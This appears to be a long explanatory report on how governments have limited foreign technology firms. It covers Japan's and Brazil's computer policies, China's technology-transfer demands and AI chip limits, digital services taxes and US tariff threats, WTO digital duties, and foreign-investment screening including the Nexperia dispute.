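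The United States pressed Japan to open its computer market, but did not get access until Japanese makers were ready. The government decided to liberalize the industry in April 1971, four months before President Nixon put a 10% surcharge on imports, so the surcharge can't explain the decision. It then organized the six main manufacturers into three pairs and gave them about ¥57 billion between 1972 and 1976 to develop rivals to IBM's new System/370, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers*. Japan fully opened the market on April 1, 1976, and the surge of foreign machines that some had feared did not come.

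The trade publication Tech Monitor put NEC's share of Japan's personal computer market in the late 1980s at 51.3%, Fujitsu's at 15.2% and IBM's at 7%. *IBM in Partnership With Japanese Firms* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that IBM gave 11 Japanese manufacturers technical details of its personal computers that year, hoping that together they could break NEC's hold on the market. MITI had used the same method against IBM, sharing technology among many weaker firms so that they could catch the strongest.

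Japanese computer makers did less well abroad. In the early 1980s, according to Time, the six largest together had less than 2% of the American market for business computers. Their best export products ran IBM's software. When IBM became less willing to share it, Hitachi tried to obtain IBM's secrets, and in 1982 American authorities arrested Hitachi employees for industrial espionage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Firm Takes Rival to Arbitration*, Fujitsu then signed a secret agreement with IBM to keep its access. Japanese makers still needed IBM's software more than twenty years after the patent deal.

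The controls kept foreign ownership very low. Foreign direct investment in Japan totaled $2.9 billion over the 25 fiscal years to 1980, according to Ministry of Finance figures, or about 0.3% of Japan's yearly output at the end of that period. This total excludes growth in the value of earlier investments. In Britain, foreign companies then owned investments worth about a tenth of yearly output. The same share in Japan would have been about $110 billion. If Americans had owned two thirds of that and earned a 10% return, the United States would have received about $7 billion more a year, around a quarter of a percent of its national income. Keeping American owners out of the world's second-largest market economy therefore had only a slight direct effect on America's share of world income.

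### Brazil: a market reserved for local firms

Brazil's military government began reserving the market for small computers for Brazilian firms in 1977. IBM and Burroughs could keep making mainframes there, but the government shut foreign firms out of microcomputers. In 1984, near the end of military rule, Congress made the policy law for eight years.

Brazilian manufacturers took apart American computers and built their own versions, at first mostly of 8-bit machines and later of the IBM PC. Legal production rose from 614 microcomputers in 1980 to 183,000 in 1986. In *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, Langer called Brazil one of the world's major microcomputer manufacturers, a surprising achievement for a developing country.

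Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, tested how good those computers were. They collected the prices and features of 513 Brazilian models from lists that a São Paulo newspaper published between October 1984 and July 1992, and estimated how much each feature, such as memory or disk space, added to the price. They could then follow the price of an equivalent computer over time and compare it with the American price.

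Dollar prices for Brazilian computers of equivalent quality fell by 4.6% a quarter between 1984 and 1990, but American prices were falling too, and Brazil stayed three to five years behind. A buyer in Brazil in 1985 got about as much computer for the money as an American had in mid-1981. The study puts the Brazilian price premium at 70% to 100%, but its year-by-year ratios imply that the premium shrank from 87% in 1984 to 27% in 1988. The lag in years and the premium are hard to reconcile, and both depend on an official exchange rate that the government sometimes froze.

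Part of the trouble was that the rules made computer manufacturers buy components from Brazilian suppliers, who had little competition and charged two to five times world prices for basic parts such as transistors and picture tubes. The manufacturers did not export, so they sold mainly to government agencies and large companies, which inspectors could easily check. Individuals bought smuggled machines, which by one estimate made up 65% of the personal computer market in 1991.

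*Measuring the performance of a protected infant industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) puts the loss to buyers at nearly 20% of what Brazilians spent on microcomputers, down from 33% in the 1993 draft. Both figures count only what buyers would have gained from lower prices. Some of that money went to Brazilian manufacturers, which reduces the loss to the country as a whole. But the estimates also leave out what Brazil's exporters lost by working with worse equipment, including carmakers that used computer-controlled machine tools.

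In September 1985 President Reagan opened an unfair-trade case against Brazil's reserved computer market under Section 301 of American trade law, which allows retaliation against foreign practices that burden American commerce. In November 1987, after Brazil refused to let local firms license Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system, he announced tariffs on about $105 million of Brazilian goods a year, a little over 1% of Brazil's exports to the United States. Brazil responded by passing a law protecting software copyright and approving a newer version of MS-DOS, but it kept the reserved market. The United States never put the tariffs into effect.

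Brazilians themselves ended the policy. Fernando Collor promised to dismantle it in his presidential campaign, and a 1991 law let the market reservation lapse in October 1992. Firms cut prices as soon as he took office in 1990, and some firms collapsed. The dollar price of equivalent computers then fell 15% a quarter, more than three times the earlier rate. In inflation-adjusted Brazilian currency, the rate of decline rose less, from 6.6% to 9.4% a quarter, so part of the jump came from the exchange rate. Many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed ended up selling for joint ventures with the multinationals the policy had kept out.

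Brazil's policy worked as its designers intended as a defense against foreign ownership. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits Brazil with limiting the influence of foreign computer companies for more than a decade. But the policy didn't produce an industry that could survive without it.

### China: technology in exchange for customers

When China opened to foreign investors under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s, it asked them for technology in return. Foreign companies usually provided it by forming a joint venture and giving the Chinese partner rights to use a design or process. *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott 2015) gives the example of General Motors, which sold over 3 million vehicles in China in 2014, about twice as many as in Europe, through 50-50 joint ventures with Chinese firms. China promised to stop requiring technology transfer when it joined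 the WTO in 2001, but the demands continued informally. In a 2012 survey by the US-China Business Council, 36% of respondents said they had been asked for technology in the previous three years as a condition of some approval.

In *Quid Pro Quo* (2015), Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott tried to estimate what the policy was worth to China, starting with patents to see what the Chinese partners were getting. The Minneapolis Fed's summary of the research, *Quid pro quo* (2013), reports on 10,075 patents that foreign companies and Chinese partners owned jointly in China. The owners had filed only 1.5% of them abroad as well, compared with 16.5% for the leading Chinese companies' patents. When a joint patent was filed abroad, the foreign company usually left its partner's name off. General Motors could therefore share a car design with its Shanghai partner without competing against the same car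 in the United States, which made the bargain easier to accept.

Nobody can observe most of the know-how that changes hands, so Holmes and colleagues inferred it with a model of the world economy. Companies in the model invest in knowledge that they can use in many countries at once, and they must give up some of it to enter China. The economists set the size of that requirement so that the model matched actual investment into China, then ran the model again without it. They estimated that the policy raised Chinese consumption by about 4.5% a year and lowered American and European consumption by about 0.5%. They also estimated that by 2010, more than half of the technology that Chinese firms owned had come from foreign companies. In the model, foreign companies invested less in new knowledge because they expected to lose some of it, which left the stock of knowledge in advanced countries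 about 5% smaller.

These large effects depend on why investment into China was so low. If weak courts or bans on foreign ownership also kept companies away, the model would attribute some of their effect to technology transfer and overstate the gain. The patent evidence is firmer, but it shows only that sharing occurred and that it usually did not extend beyond China.

Prescott thought that the United States had little leverage. In the model, China would have kept the policy even if advanced countries had copied it, because Chinese firms had so little technology to lose. He expected China to change course as it grew more advanced. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs, partly to punish China for forced technology transfer, and by the end of 2019 they covered about $370 billion of Chinese goods a year. A Chinese law that took effect in 2020 forbids officials to force technology transfer,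 and in 2022 China ended the ownership limit on passenger car plants. By then Chinese brands were strong in electric cars, so China needed the limit less. Both the tariffs and the technological progress that Prescott pointed to could explain these concessions.

### Did blocking create China's internet companies?

In 2009 China blocked YouTube, then Facebook and Twitter. Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010 rather than keep censoring results, and China had blocked nearly all of its services by the end of 2014. Meanwhile, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu grew to be among the world's largest internet companies. The blocking probably helped in some markets, but several of the biggest Chinese successes came against American companies that China had let in.

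eBay bought China's leading auction site in 2003 and lost the market within a few years to Alibaba's Taobao, which charged sellers nothing. Uber was losing about $1 billion a year in China when it sold its business there to its local competitor Didi in 2016. Amazon closed its Chinese marketplace in 2019. Tencent launched WeChat in 2011, and it was already the country's main messaging app when China blocked WhatsApp in 2017. Baidu had about 60% of the search market at the end of 2009, when Google still had roughly a third.

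The case for blocking is stronger in search and social networks. Baidu picked up most of Google's third of the Chinese search market, which was worth a great deal. Sina launched Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, in August 2009, weeks after China blocked Twitter. Facebook became the main social network in most countries it could enter. But blocking wasn't always necessary, since Naver in South Korea and Yandex in Russia led their search markets while competing with Google. Like Baidu, they had started early and handled the local language well.

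The Chinese state played a larger role than the record of companies like eBay suggests. Foreign internet firms needed licenses that officials could delay, had to follow censorship rules issued with little warning, and could not own some kinds of business outright. An American company could therefore operate legally in China and still be at a disadvantage.

Foreigners still profited from China's internet industry even though China blocked some foreign services. The South African company Naspers bought 46.5% of Tencent in 2001 for about $32 million, and the American company Yahoo bought 40% of Alibaba in 2005 in exchange for $1 billion and Yahoo's Chinese operations. Chinese rules barred foreigners from holding internet licenses, so both investors owned shares in offshore companies that controlled the license holders by contract. Much of the income from the companies' Chinese output therefore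 belonged to foreign shareholders. A country that wants to limit a dominant economy's share of world income would have to watch who owns its own leading companies as well as which foreign services its citizens use.

China's AI industry has grown behind barriers on both sides. China blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023. Brazil's microcomputers never came nearly that close. Chinese developers kept the gap this small partly by using foreign technology, including American chips and published research. Leicht, in Asterisk, expects such fast followers to struggle as computing power becomes more expensive, because their funding is falling further behind that of the leading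 American companies.

American export rules limit which AI chips China can buy, and China has added limits of its own. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to press reports. Two months later, the press reported that new data centers with state funding could use only Chinese chips. When the United States decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Chinese customs officers at first held the chips back, but the Chinese government approved some purchases in January 2026.

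These limits guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, as MITI's obstruction of the IBM 1401 did for Japanese computer makers. They also risk making Chinese AI developers pay more for less computing power, as happened to Brazil's carmakers. The approvals suggest the government takes that risk seriously, since its AI companies need the chips now and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough.

### Why Brazil fell behind

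| | Japan's mainframes | Brazil's microcomputers | China's joint ventures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of foreign technology | Patent licenses and deals with American makers | Copies of American designs | Foreign partners |
| Foreign ownership | IBM kept its subsidiary, others needed approval | None in microcomputers | Usually up to half |
| Exports | Small at first, growing from the mid-1970s | None | Mostly outside the bargain, since the partner's rights stopped at the border |
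| Result | Outsold foreign machines at home from 1968 | Three to five years behind | Foreign technology made up over half of Chinese firms' stock by 2010 |

Japan and China limited foreign ownership while keeping foreign technology coming in. Japan paid royalties and China offered access to its customers, which gave foreign companies a reason to keep supplying technology. Brazil's microcomputer makers had to work out each new American design for themselves after it came out, and Brazil's policy delayed even a license for MS-DOS. Competition among American companies made Japan's task easier. IBM would give Japanese firms only its patents, but its rivals sold them the rest of the technology they needed, much as independent oil companies had helped Libya get better terms from the large ones. A state that faces a single supplier would have a harder time.

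Market size gave China much of its bargaining power, because a carmaker that left would have lost millions of customers. Japan was also a large market, the second-largest market economy by 1968. Brazil's market was big enough to keep IBM and Burroughs making mainframes there, but its legal microcomputer sales peaked at only $746 million in 1986. Many manufacturers shared those sales, so few could make enough computers to bring their costs down, and exports would have given them more customers.

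Economists often credit East Asia's success to export discipline, meaning that governments helped firms that could sell abroad and so let foreign customers judge their products. Batista (2010), in *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil*, judges Brazil's electronics policy by its exports and calls its reputation "dreadful". Japan's mainframe makers don't fit this explanation well, because they had won the home market years before they exported much. Their discipline came from competing with one another and with IBM, which by then was making computers in Japan.

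Japan's civilian aircraft program, backed by the same ministry, had no such competition. A half-public company designed the YS-11 airliner and paid six manufacturers their costs plus a profit to build the parts, so the manufacturers would not lose money if the plane sold badly. By the 1969 fiscal year the company's losses exceeded its capital by ¥8.6 billion, and it lost another ¥14.5 billion the next year. Japan had plenty of technology and a good-sized economy, but these were not enough when the manufacturers did not have to worry about sales. Brazil's computer makers competed with one another, but their customers could not legally buy anything better.

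Leicht argues that Japan and South Korea could shelter their industries and later reopen because they were growing faster than the rest of the world, and he doubts that today's middle powers could do the same with AI. Japan's economy grew by about 9% a year between 1950 and 1973, more than twice the American rate. China's grew by about 10% a year between 1990 and 2010, roughly four times the American rate. Brazil's grew more slowly than America's in the 1980s. Protection does not explain all of these differences, since Japan and China were poor countries catching up in nearly every industry. Japan's share of world output rose from about 3% to 8% between 1950 and 1973, and computers accounted for only a small part of that increase.

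Brazil's computers improved almost as fast as American ones but stayed years behind, because even matching the leader's pace would only have kept the gap from growing. The cost of such a gap depends on how fast the technology improves. If the price of equivalent computing power falls by 20% a year, a country three years behind pays about twice as much for it as the leader does. If the price halves every year, the country pays eight times as much.

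## Taxes on American digital services and the retaliation against them

China could push Google out because Baidu was ready to replace it, but most countries had no domestic substitute. Their citizens used American search engines, marketplaces and social networks, whose owners paid little local tax, and from the late 2010s several governments began taxing these companies' sales. The United States threatened tariffs in response, which led some governments to drop their taxes, but the largest ones in Europe remained.

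### A tax on revenue

Digital services taxes are charged on revenue from local users. France's 3% tax covers online marketplaces and targeted advertising. It applies only to companies with more than €750 million of such revenue worldwide and €25 million in France, which exempts nearly all French companies.

Tax treaties made it hard for governments to tax American digital companies' profits. A country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory, and a search engine doesn't need one. Even a company with a local office can send most of its local revenue to an affiliate in a low-tax country as fees or royalties, leaving little profit to tax. A tax on revenue is harder to avoid because it can be based on where the users are.

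The drawback of a revenue tax is that it ignores costs. A 3% tax takes 10% of the profit of a company that keeps 30 cents of every euro of revenue, but 60% of the profit of one that keeps 5 cents.

| Country | Rate | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3% since 2019 | About €890 million |
| United Kingdom | 2% since 2020 | About £800 million (2024–25) |
| Italy | 3% since 2020 | About €450 million (2024) |
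| Spain | 3% since 2021 | About €375 million (2024) |
| Austria | 5% since 2020, on online advertising only | About €120 million (2024) |

The French figure comes from Erculisse (2026), in *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %*.

The companies pass on some of the cost. Google adds 2% to the price of advertisements shown in France and will raise this to 3% in January 2027, according to Clubic's *Taxe numérique européenne à 3%* (2026). A French firm that spends €1,000 on advertising will then pay a €30 surcharge, which covers almost the whole tax.

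Clubic also summarizes a May 2026 study by Dominika Langenmayr and Rohit Reddy Muddasani, which compared Amazon's own prices with those of outside merchants selling the same products on its site. Only the merchants pay Amazon's fees. After France introduced its tax, the merchants' prices rose by about 2% relative to Amazon's, or 35 cents on a typical product. In Italy, where Amazon raised its fees less, the effect was close to zero.

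The French estimate looks too large to be due to the tax alone. Amazon owes 3% of its fee, so the fee would have to be two thirds of the product's price for the tax to add 2%. Either the merchants passed on more than the tax, or something else raised their prices too. The difference between France and Italy is more informative because it suggests that local buyers pay when the company chooses to raise its fees.

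### Investigations and a truce

The United States challenged France's tax first. In July 2019 the US Trade Representative (USTR), the official in charge of trade policy, opened an investigation of it under Section 301, the law Reagan had used against Brazil's computer policy. USTR concluded in December that the tax discriminated against American companies, and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne, cheese and handbags. The two presidents agreed in January 2020 to hold off while they negotiated, and France postponed collecting the tax.

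In June 2020 USTR opened investigations of nine other countries and the European Union. The following month it set a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, but suspended it before it took effect. In June 2021 the Biden administration likewise set and suspended a 25% tariff on about $2.1 billion of goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey. These tariffs were roughly proportionate to the digital taxes. The French one would have raised about $325 million a year, somewhat less than the French tax raised at the time.

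Meanwhile, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was running talks on a replacement for these taxes. Under a plan called Pillar One, countries could tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals based on where their customers were. In October 2021, Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain promised to drop their taxes once Pillar One took effect, though they could keep collecting them until then, and the United States canceled its tariffs. The Pillar One treaty never opened for signature, and in the first week of his second term Trump ordered the United States out of the talks, as Interfax's *Трамп поручил расследовать действия ЕС в отношении технологических компаний США* recounts.

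### Canada and India give way

Canada passed a 3% digital services tax in 2024 that applied to revenue going back to 2022. American companies were due to make the first payments, about $2 billion, on June 30, 2025. Three days earlier, Trump broke off all trade talks with Canada. On June 29 the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

India had charged foreign companies 6% on online advertising since 2016 and 2% on other online sales since 2020. It dropped the 2% tax in August 2024 and the 6% tax on April 1, 2025, the day before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

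Neither country gained much by giving up its tax, because the United States had other grievances. Trump raised his tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35% that August. In the same month, the tariff on Indian goods reached 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil.

### The European taxes in 2026

The May 2025 trade agreement between Britain and the United States left Britain's 2% digital services tax in place. The EU's agreement that summer capped most American tariffs on European goods at 15% but left digital taxes in dispute, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*.

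In June 2026, before a summit in France, Trump said he would "have no choice" but to put a 100% tariff on French wine unless France abolished its digital services tax. President Emmanuel Macron refused. On June 26 Trump extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposes such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade agreements, as The Media Line's *President Trump Threatens 100% Tariffs on Countries Imposing Digital Taxes* reports.

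In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, which removed his quickest way of imposing them. Section 301 still allows high tariffs, but the US Trade Representative (USTR) has to investigate and consult the public first. In July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU, mainly over its fines on companies such as Apple and Google. On November 25 USTR proposed tariffs on EU goods for a different reason, excess manufacturing capacity. They would be up to 15%, or 20% if consultations go badly (National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026)).

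By then, European politicians were discussing higher taxes. In October the French parliament's finance committee voted to raise the digital services tax from 3% to 15%, which Erculisse says would have brought in nearly €4 billion a year. The full chamber rejected the increase later that month (Musset 2026, *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés*).

In November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed an EU-wide 3% digital tax to help fund the bloc's budget. A member of the European Parliament working on the plan estimates it could raise up to €6 billion a year. The State Department objected that it would discriminate against American companies. After the leaders met, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026)).

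An EU tax on digital services needs the agreement of all 27 members. Ireland, where many of the American companies have their European headquarters, opposes it. Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are also reluctant, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. A single government that fears American tariffs, or profits from hosting American companies, can therefore block an EU tax, though it cannot stop France from acting alone. The EU shelved a similar 2018 plan in favor of the OECD talks.

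### Why some countries could refuse

How much a country sells to the United States explains a good deal.

| Country | Share of goods exports going to the United States, 2024 | What happened to the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | About 76% | Withdrawn two days after talks broke off |
| India | About 20% | Repealed |
| United Kingdom | About 16% | Kept |
| France | About 8% | Kept |

Canada could not risk a breakdown in trade talks over a tax worth roughly C$1.4 billion a year. France could take that risk more easily, and it belongs to a trading bloc that would probably retaliate on its behalf. But India and Britain depend on exports to the United States to a similar degree, so exports alone do not explain why they acted differently. India also had less revenue at stake, since its taxes raised only about $400 million a year, and it wanted a trade agreement that Britain was already close to getting.

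France would still suffer if Trump carried out his threat. It sells roughly €47 billion of goods a year to the United States, more than fifty times what its digital tax raises. Macron's refusal makes sense only if he doubts the threat, or if he thinks giving in would invite further demands, as Canada's experience suggests it might.

### Customs duties on data

A customs duty would protect a local AI company because it applies only to imports, whereas a digital services tax applies in principle to domestic and foreign companies alike. WTO members had agreed not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, but that moratorium lapsed in March 2026, when they met in Yaoundé, Cameroon.

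The moratorium ended largely because of a dispute about farming. Brazil blocked the final text at the last minute to protest the lack of progress in agriculture talks, according to diplomats quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026). The moratorium had lapsed once before, from 1999 to 2001, without lasting effect.

Some developing countries had wanted the WTO's moratorium on e-commerce tariffs to end for years. A 2019 UNCTAD paper estimated that it cost them up to $10 billion in tariff revenue in 2017. The OECD replied that they could recover most of this by charging value-added tax on imported digital services (TechCentral's *WTO showdown looms over e-commerce tariff moratorium*). But the tax wouldn't protect local sellers, because they pay it too.

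India, long the best-known opponent of the WTO moratorium on digital duties, changed its position this year and supported extending it to 2030, with conditions. Ambey (2026), in *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*, suggests that India's exports explain the change, since it sold $328 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025. India has reason to fear that if it imposed a duty, other countries would do the same to its exports.

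Duties on AI services would be hard to administer, partly because WTO members never agreed on what an "electronic transmission" is or whether the term covers the content as well as the sending of it. Business Standard's *India should avoid digital tariffs despite WTO moratorium lapse* points out that digital goods pass through no customs checkpoint and that officials would struggle to determine their origin and value. For example, an American company might answer a Kenyan user's question from a data center in Ireland, and the user might pay a monthly fee or nothing, so it would be easier to tax any payment than each answer.

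The end of the moratorium did not free every government to charge duties on electronic transmissions. The EU and the United States promised not to in a joint statement in August 2025. Malaysia and Cambodia made similar promises in trade agreements with the United States that October, and also agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. These two governments accepted limits on their own tariffs to get better terms on American ones, whereas Qing China gave up control of its tariff after losing a war.

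The separate agreement among 67 WTO members binds only its participants. The United States is not one of them, so a duty on American AI services would not obviously break it. The agreement's status is uncertain because India and Pakistan, later joined by the United States and Brazil, have questioned its place in the WTO (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)).

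A country that suffered American retaliation over a legal duty could complain to the WTO, but it might never get a binding ruling. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore block enforcement by appealing, as Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) explains.

### Do any of these taxes apply to AI?

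No country appears to have enacted a tax or tariff aimed specifically at foreign AI services. Existing digital services taxes cover some AI income, such as revenue from advertisements that a chatbot shows to French users. They generally do not cover subscriptions or the fees that businesses pay to use a model. Costa's proposal, which covers advertising, platform commissions and the sale of user data, would seem to exclude these as well. India's broader 2% tax probably would have applied to AI subscriptions, but India has abolished it.

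On October 30, 2026, the French parliament voted 11 to 10, with most deputies absent, to charge content providers €0.055 for each gigabyte they sent to French internet users. Supporters expected the tax to raise €10 billion a year. Five days later the chamber rejected the whole revenue part of the budget, including the tax, by 458 votes to none (TechRadar's *La France abandonne sa taxe sur les données Internet*).

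Even if the tax had survived, it would have missed most AI services. A thousand-word chatbot answer is about six kilobytes, so a gigabyte could carry many thousands of them for less than six cents in tax. An hour of high-definition video uses roughly three gigabytes, so a tax on data volume falls on companies like Netflix. An AI company could sell very valuable advice and owe almost nothing.

### How much the taxes took

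The five European taxes together raise about €2.8 billion a year (roughly $3.2 billion), equal to about 0.01% of American national income. The American loss is smaller, because American companies pay only part of the taxes and pass some of that on. An EU-wide tax at the highest estimate, together with the British one, would bring the total to about $8 billion, still less than 0.03% of American national income.

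The United States needed little pressure to get some countries to drop their digital services taxes. It never collected the tariffs it announced in 2020 and 2021, and Canada dropped its tax two days after the United States broke off trade talks. The same methods have not ended France's tax in seven years, although they may have discouraged other governments from introducing one. French advertisers largely pay the 3% tax, and the French parliament declined to raise it to 15%, so the American response to that rate remains untested.

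## Investment screening since 2018

Investment screening lets a government stop a foreign company from buying a local business. Governments have used it much more since 2018, when the United States rewrote its screening law, mainly out of concern about Chinese purchases of American technology. By UNCTAD's count, about 40 countries screened foreign investment on national security grounds at the end of 2023. Several more have started since, including Ireland and Cyprus.

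### How an American review works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that dates from 1975. Before the 2018 reform, it could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business. The reform extended its reviews to smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake brings a board seat or access to inside information. It also added purchases of land near military bases and ports.

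Most filings are voluntary. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, investors have to file in two situations. One is an investment in a company that makes or develops a critical technology, which the rules define mostly by reference to export controls. The other is a purchase of a large stake in a company with sensitive technology, infrastructure or data by a buyer in which a foreign government has a large stake of its own. A review then goes through these steps:

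1. The parties send in a short declaration or a full notice. The committee has 30 days to respond to a declaration, and it can clear the deal, ask for a full notice or say that it cannot decide.
2. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days.
3. If doubts remain, the committee investigates for up to 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
4. If it finds a security risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions.
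5. If no conditions would remove the risk and the parties don't give up, the committee refers the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to prohibit it.

Reviews can run past these limits, because parties who run out of time can withdraw their notice and file again. They did so 51 times in 2025.

The conditions may require a buyer to keep the American company's computer networks separate from its own, leave certain facilities in the United States, or accept a director approved by the government. The committee was monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025. In January 2025, President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. Trump let the purchase go ahead in June, after Nippon Steel had signed a security agreement and given the government a "golden share" with a veto over some decisions.

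Companies file voluntarily because a cleared deal is normally safe from further review. CFIUS can review an unfiled deal at any time, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video displays that it had bought more than five years earlier. Officials search press reports, tips and intelligence for unfiled deals. In 2025 they found thousands of possible ones, investigated 90 and requested filings for nine.

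### The European rules

The EU's first screening regulation applied from October 2020. It set up a system for member states to tell one another and the European Commission about the deals they were reviewing, but it did not require any of them to screen. Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* lists the weaknesses that led to its revision, including loopholes in the definition of a foreign investor and the lack of a common minimum standard.

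The European Union's revised screening rules, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), will apply from January 17, 2028 (Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026)). Every member must then screen foreign investment in a minimum list of sectors. This will change little in most countries, because 26 of the 27 members already had screening laws and Cyprus's took effect in April 2026 (JD Supra's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*). The revised rules also cover foreigners who invest through a subsidiary inside the EU (Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026)).

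The minimum list's AI coverage focuses on general-purpose AI relevant to space or defense, according to JD Supra, so a member state would not have to screen the purchase of a company whose AI runs warehouses or translates contracts. The list is broader on chips, covering research, development and production, according to Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*. Data centers come under critical digital infrastructure, and each country assesses for itself which operators are critical.

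EU member states can screen more than the minimum, and each makes its own decisions. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* therefore predicts that substantial differences between countries will remain. An AI company that failed to get approval in one member state could buy a company in a more welcoming one and sell to the whole EU from there.

### How many deals screening stops

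Companies filed 207 full notices with CFIUS in 2025. Leaving out the 51 that they withdrew and filed again, 156 reached an outcome.

| Outcome of 2025 notices | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared without conditions | About 129 | 83% |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 | 10% |
| Abandoned over security concerns | 7 | 4% |
| Prohibited by the president | 2 | 1% |
| Abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 | 2% |

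The first number is what remains after subtracting the others, so it may include a few notices that the committee rejected as incomplete. Security concerns stopped nine deals, or about 6%. Including the 92 deals that the committee cleared on a short declaration lowers the share to below 4%.

Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that blocked deals rose slightly because parties filed more sensitive ones. Conditions became less common, which Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* attributes partly to government shutdowns and partly to Trump's policy of speeding up investment. European figures are similar. Of the cases EU members formally screened in 2024, they approved about 86% without conditions and 9% with conditions, and blocked about 1%.

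Screening of this kind does not cap foreign ownership. Foreign direct investment in the United States grew by about $330 billion in 2024, to $5.7 trillion, about a fifth of yearly output. Japan's postwar approvals kept the same ratio below 1%. Those approvals depended on whether Japan needed a particular foreign investor, while CFIUS may consider only whether a deal endangers national security. Its closest equivalent to a cap is a 2022 instruction to consider investment trends across an industry, so that a series of small purchases can count against the next one.

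A European government that refused American purchases simply to cap total American ownership would probably lose in court. EU law protects the movement of capital to and from non-member countries, though it lets members screen investments on grounds of security or public order.

The approval rates understate the effect of screening because they leave out buyers who never try. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018. China's own capital controls and American reviews both contributed to the fall, and few Chinese companies have since tried to buy a large American technology firm. Screening can therefore work almost like a cap on investment from a country whose investors a government generally distrusts. American investors have not met that kind of distrust in Europe. France has blocked American purchases of Photonis, which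 makes night-vision equipment, and Segault, which makes valves for nuclear submarines, but both were small military suppliers.

The United States also encourages other countries to screen foreign investment. The Treasury says that in 2025 American negotiators obtained promises on investment security in trade agreements for the first time. Screening laws are aimed mainly at China, but a government could later apply the same procedures to American buyers.

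### Nexperia

A government can also discover that a company foreigners already own poses a threat. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018, and the Dutch screening law, which took effect in 2023, does not cover that purchase.

In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia, on a list of companies that need a license to buy American technology. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials later warned the Dutch government that worse measures would follow unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency supply law from 1952 to give its economics minister a veto over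 Nexperia's decisions. Days later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang, whom Nexperia's European managers had accused of a conflict of interest, and placed Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which had handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Nissan cut output at two factories. China lifted the ban after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October, and in November the Dutch government gave up its veto as a "show of goodwill" (The Independent, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*).

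The Dutch court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia. Wingtech said in May that it would seek about $8 billion in arbitration against the Dutch state, more than twice what it had paid for Nexperia (IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026)). In August a court in Dongguan froze about $300 million of Nexperia's assets.

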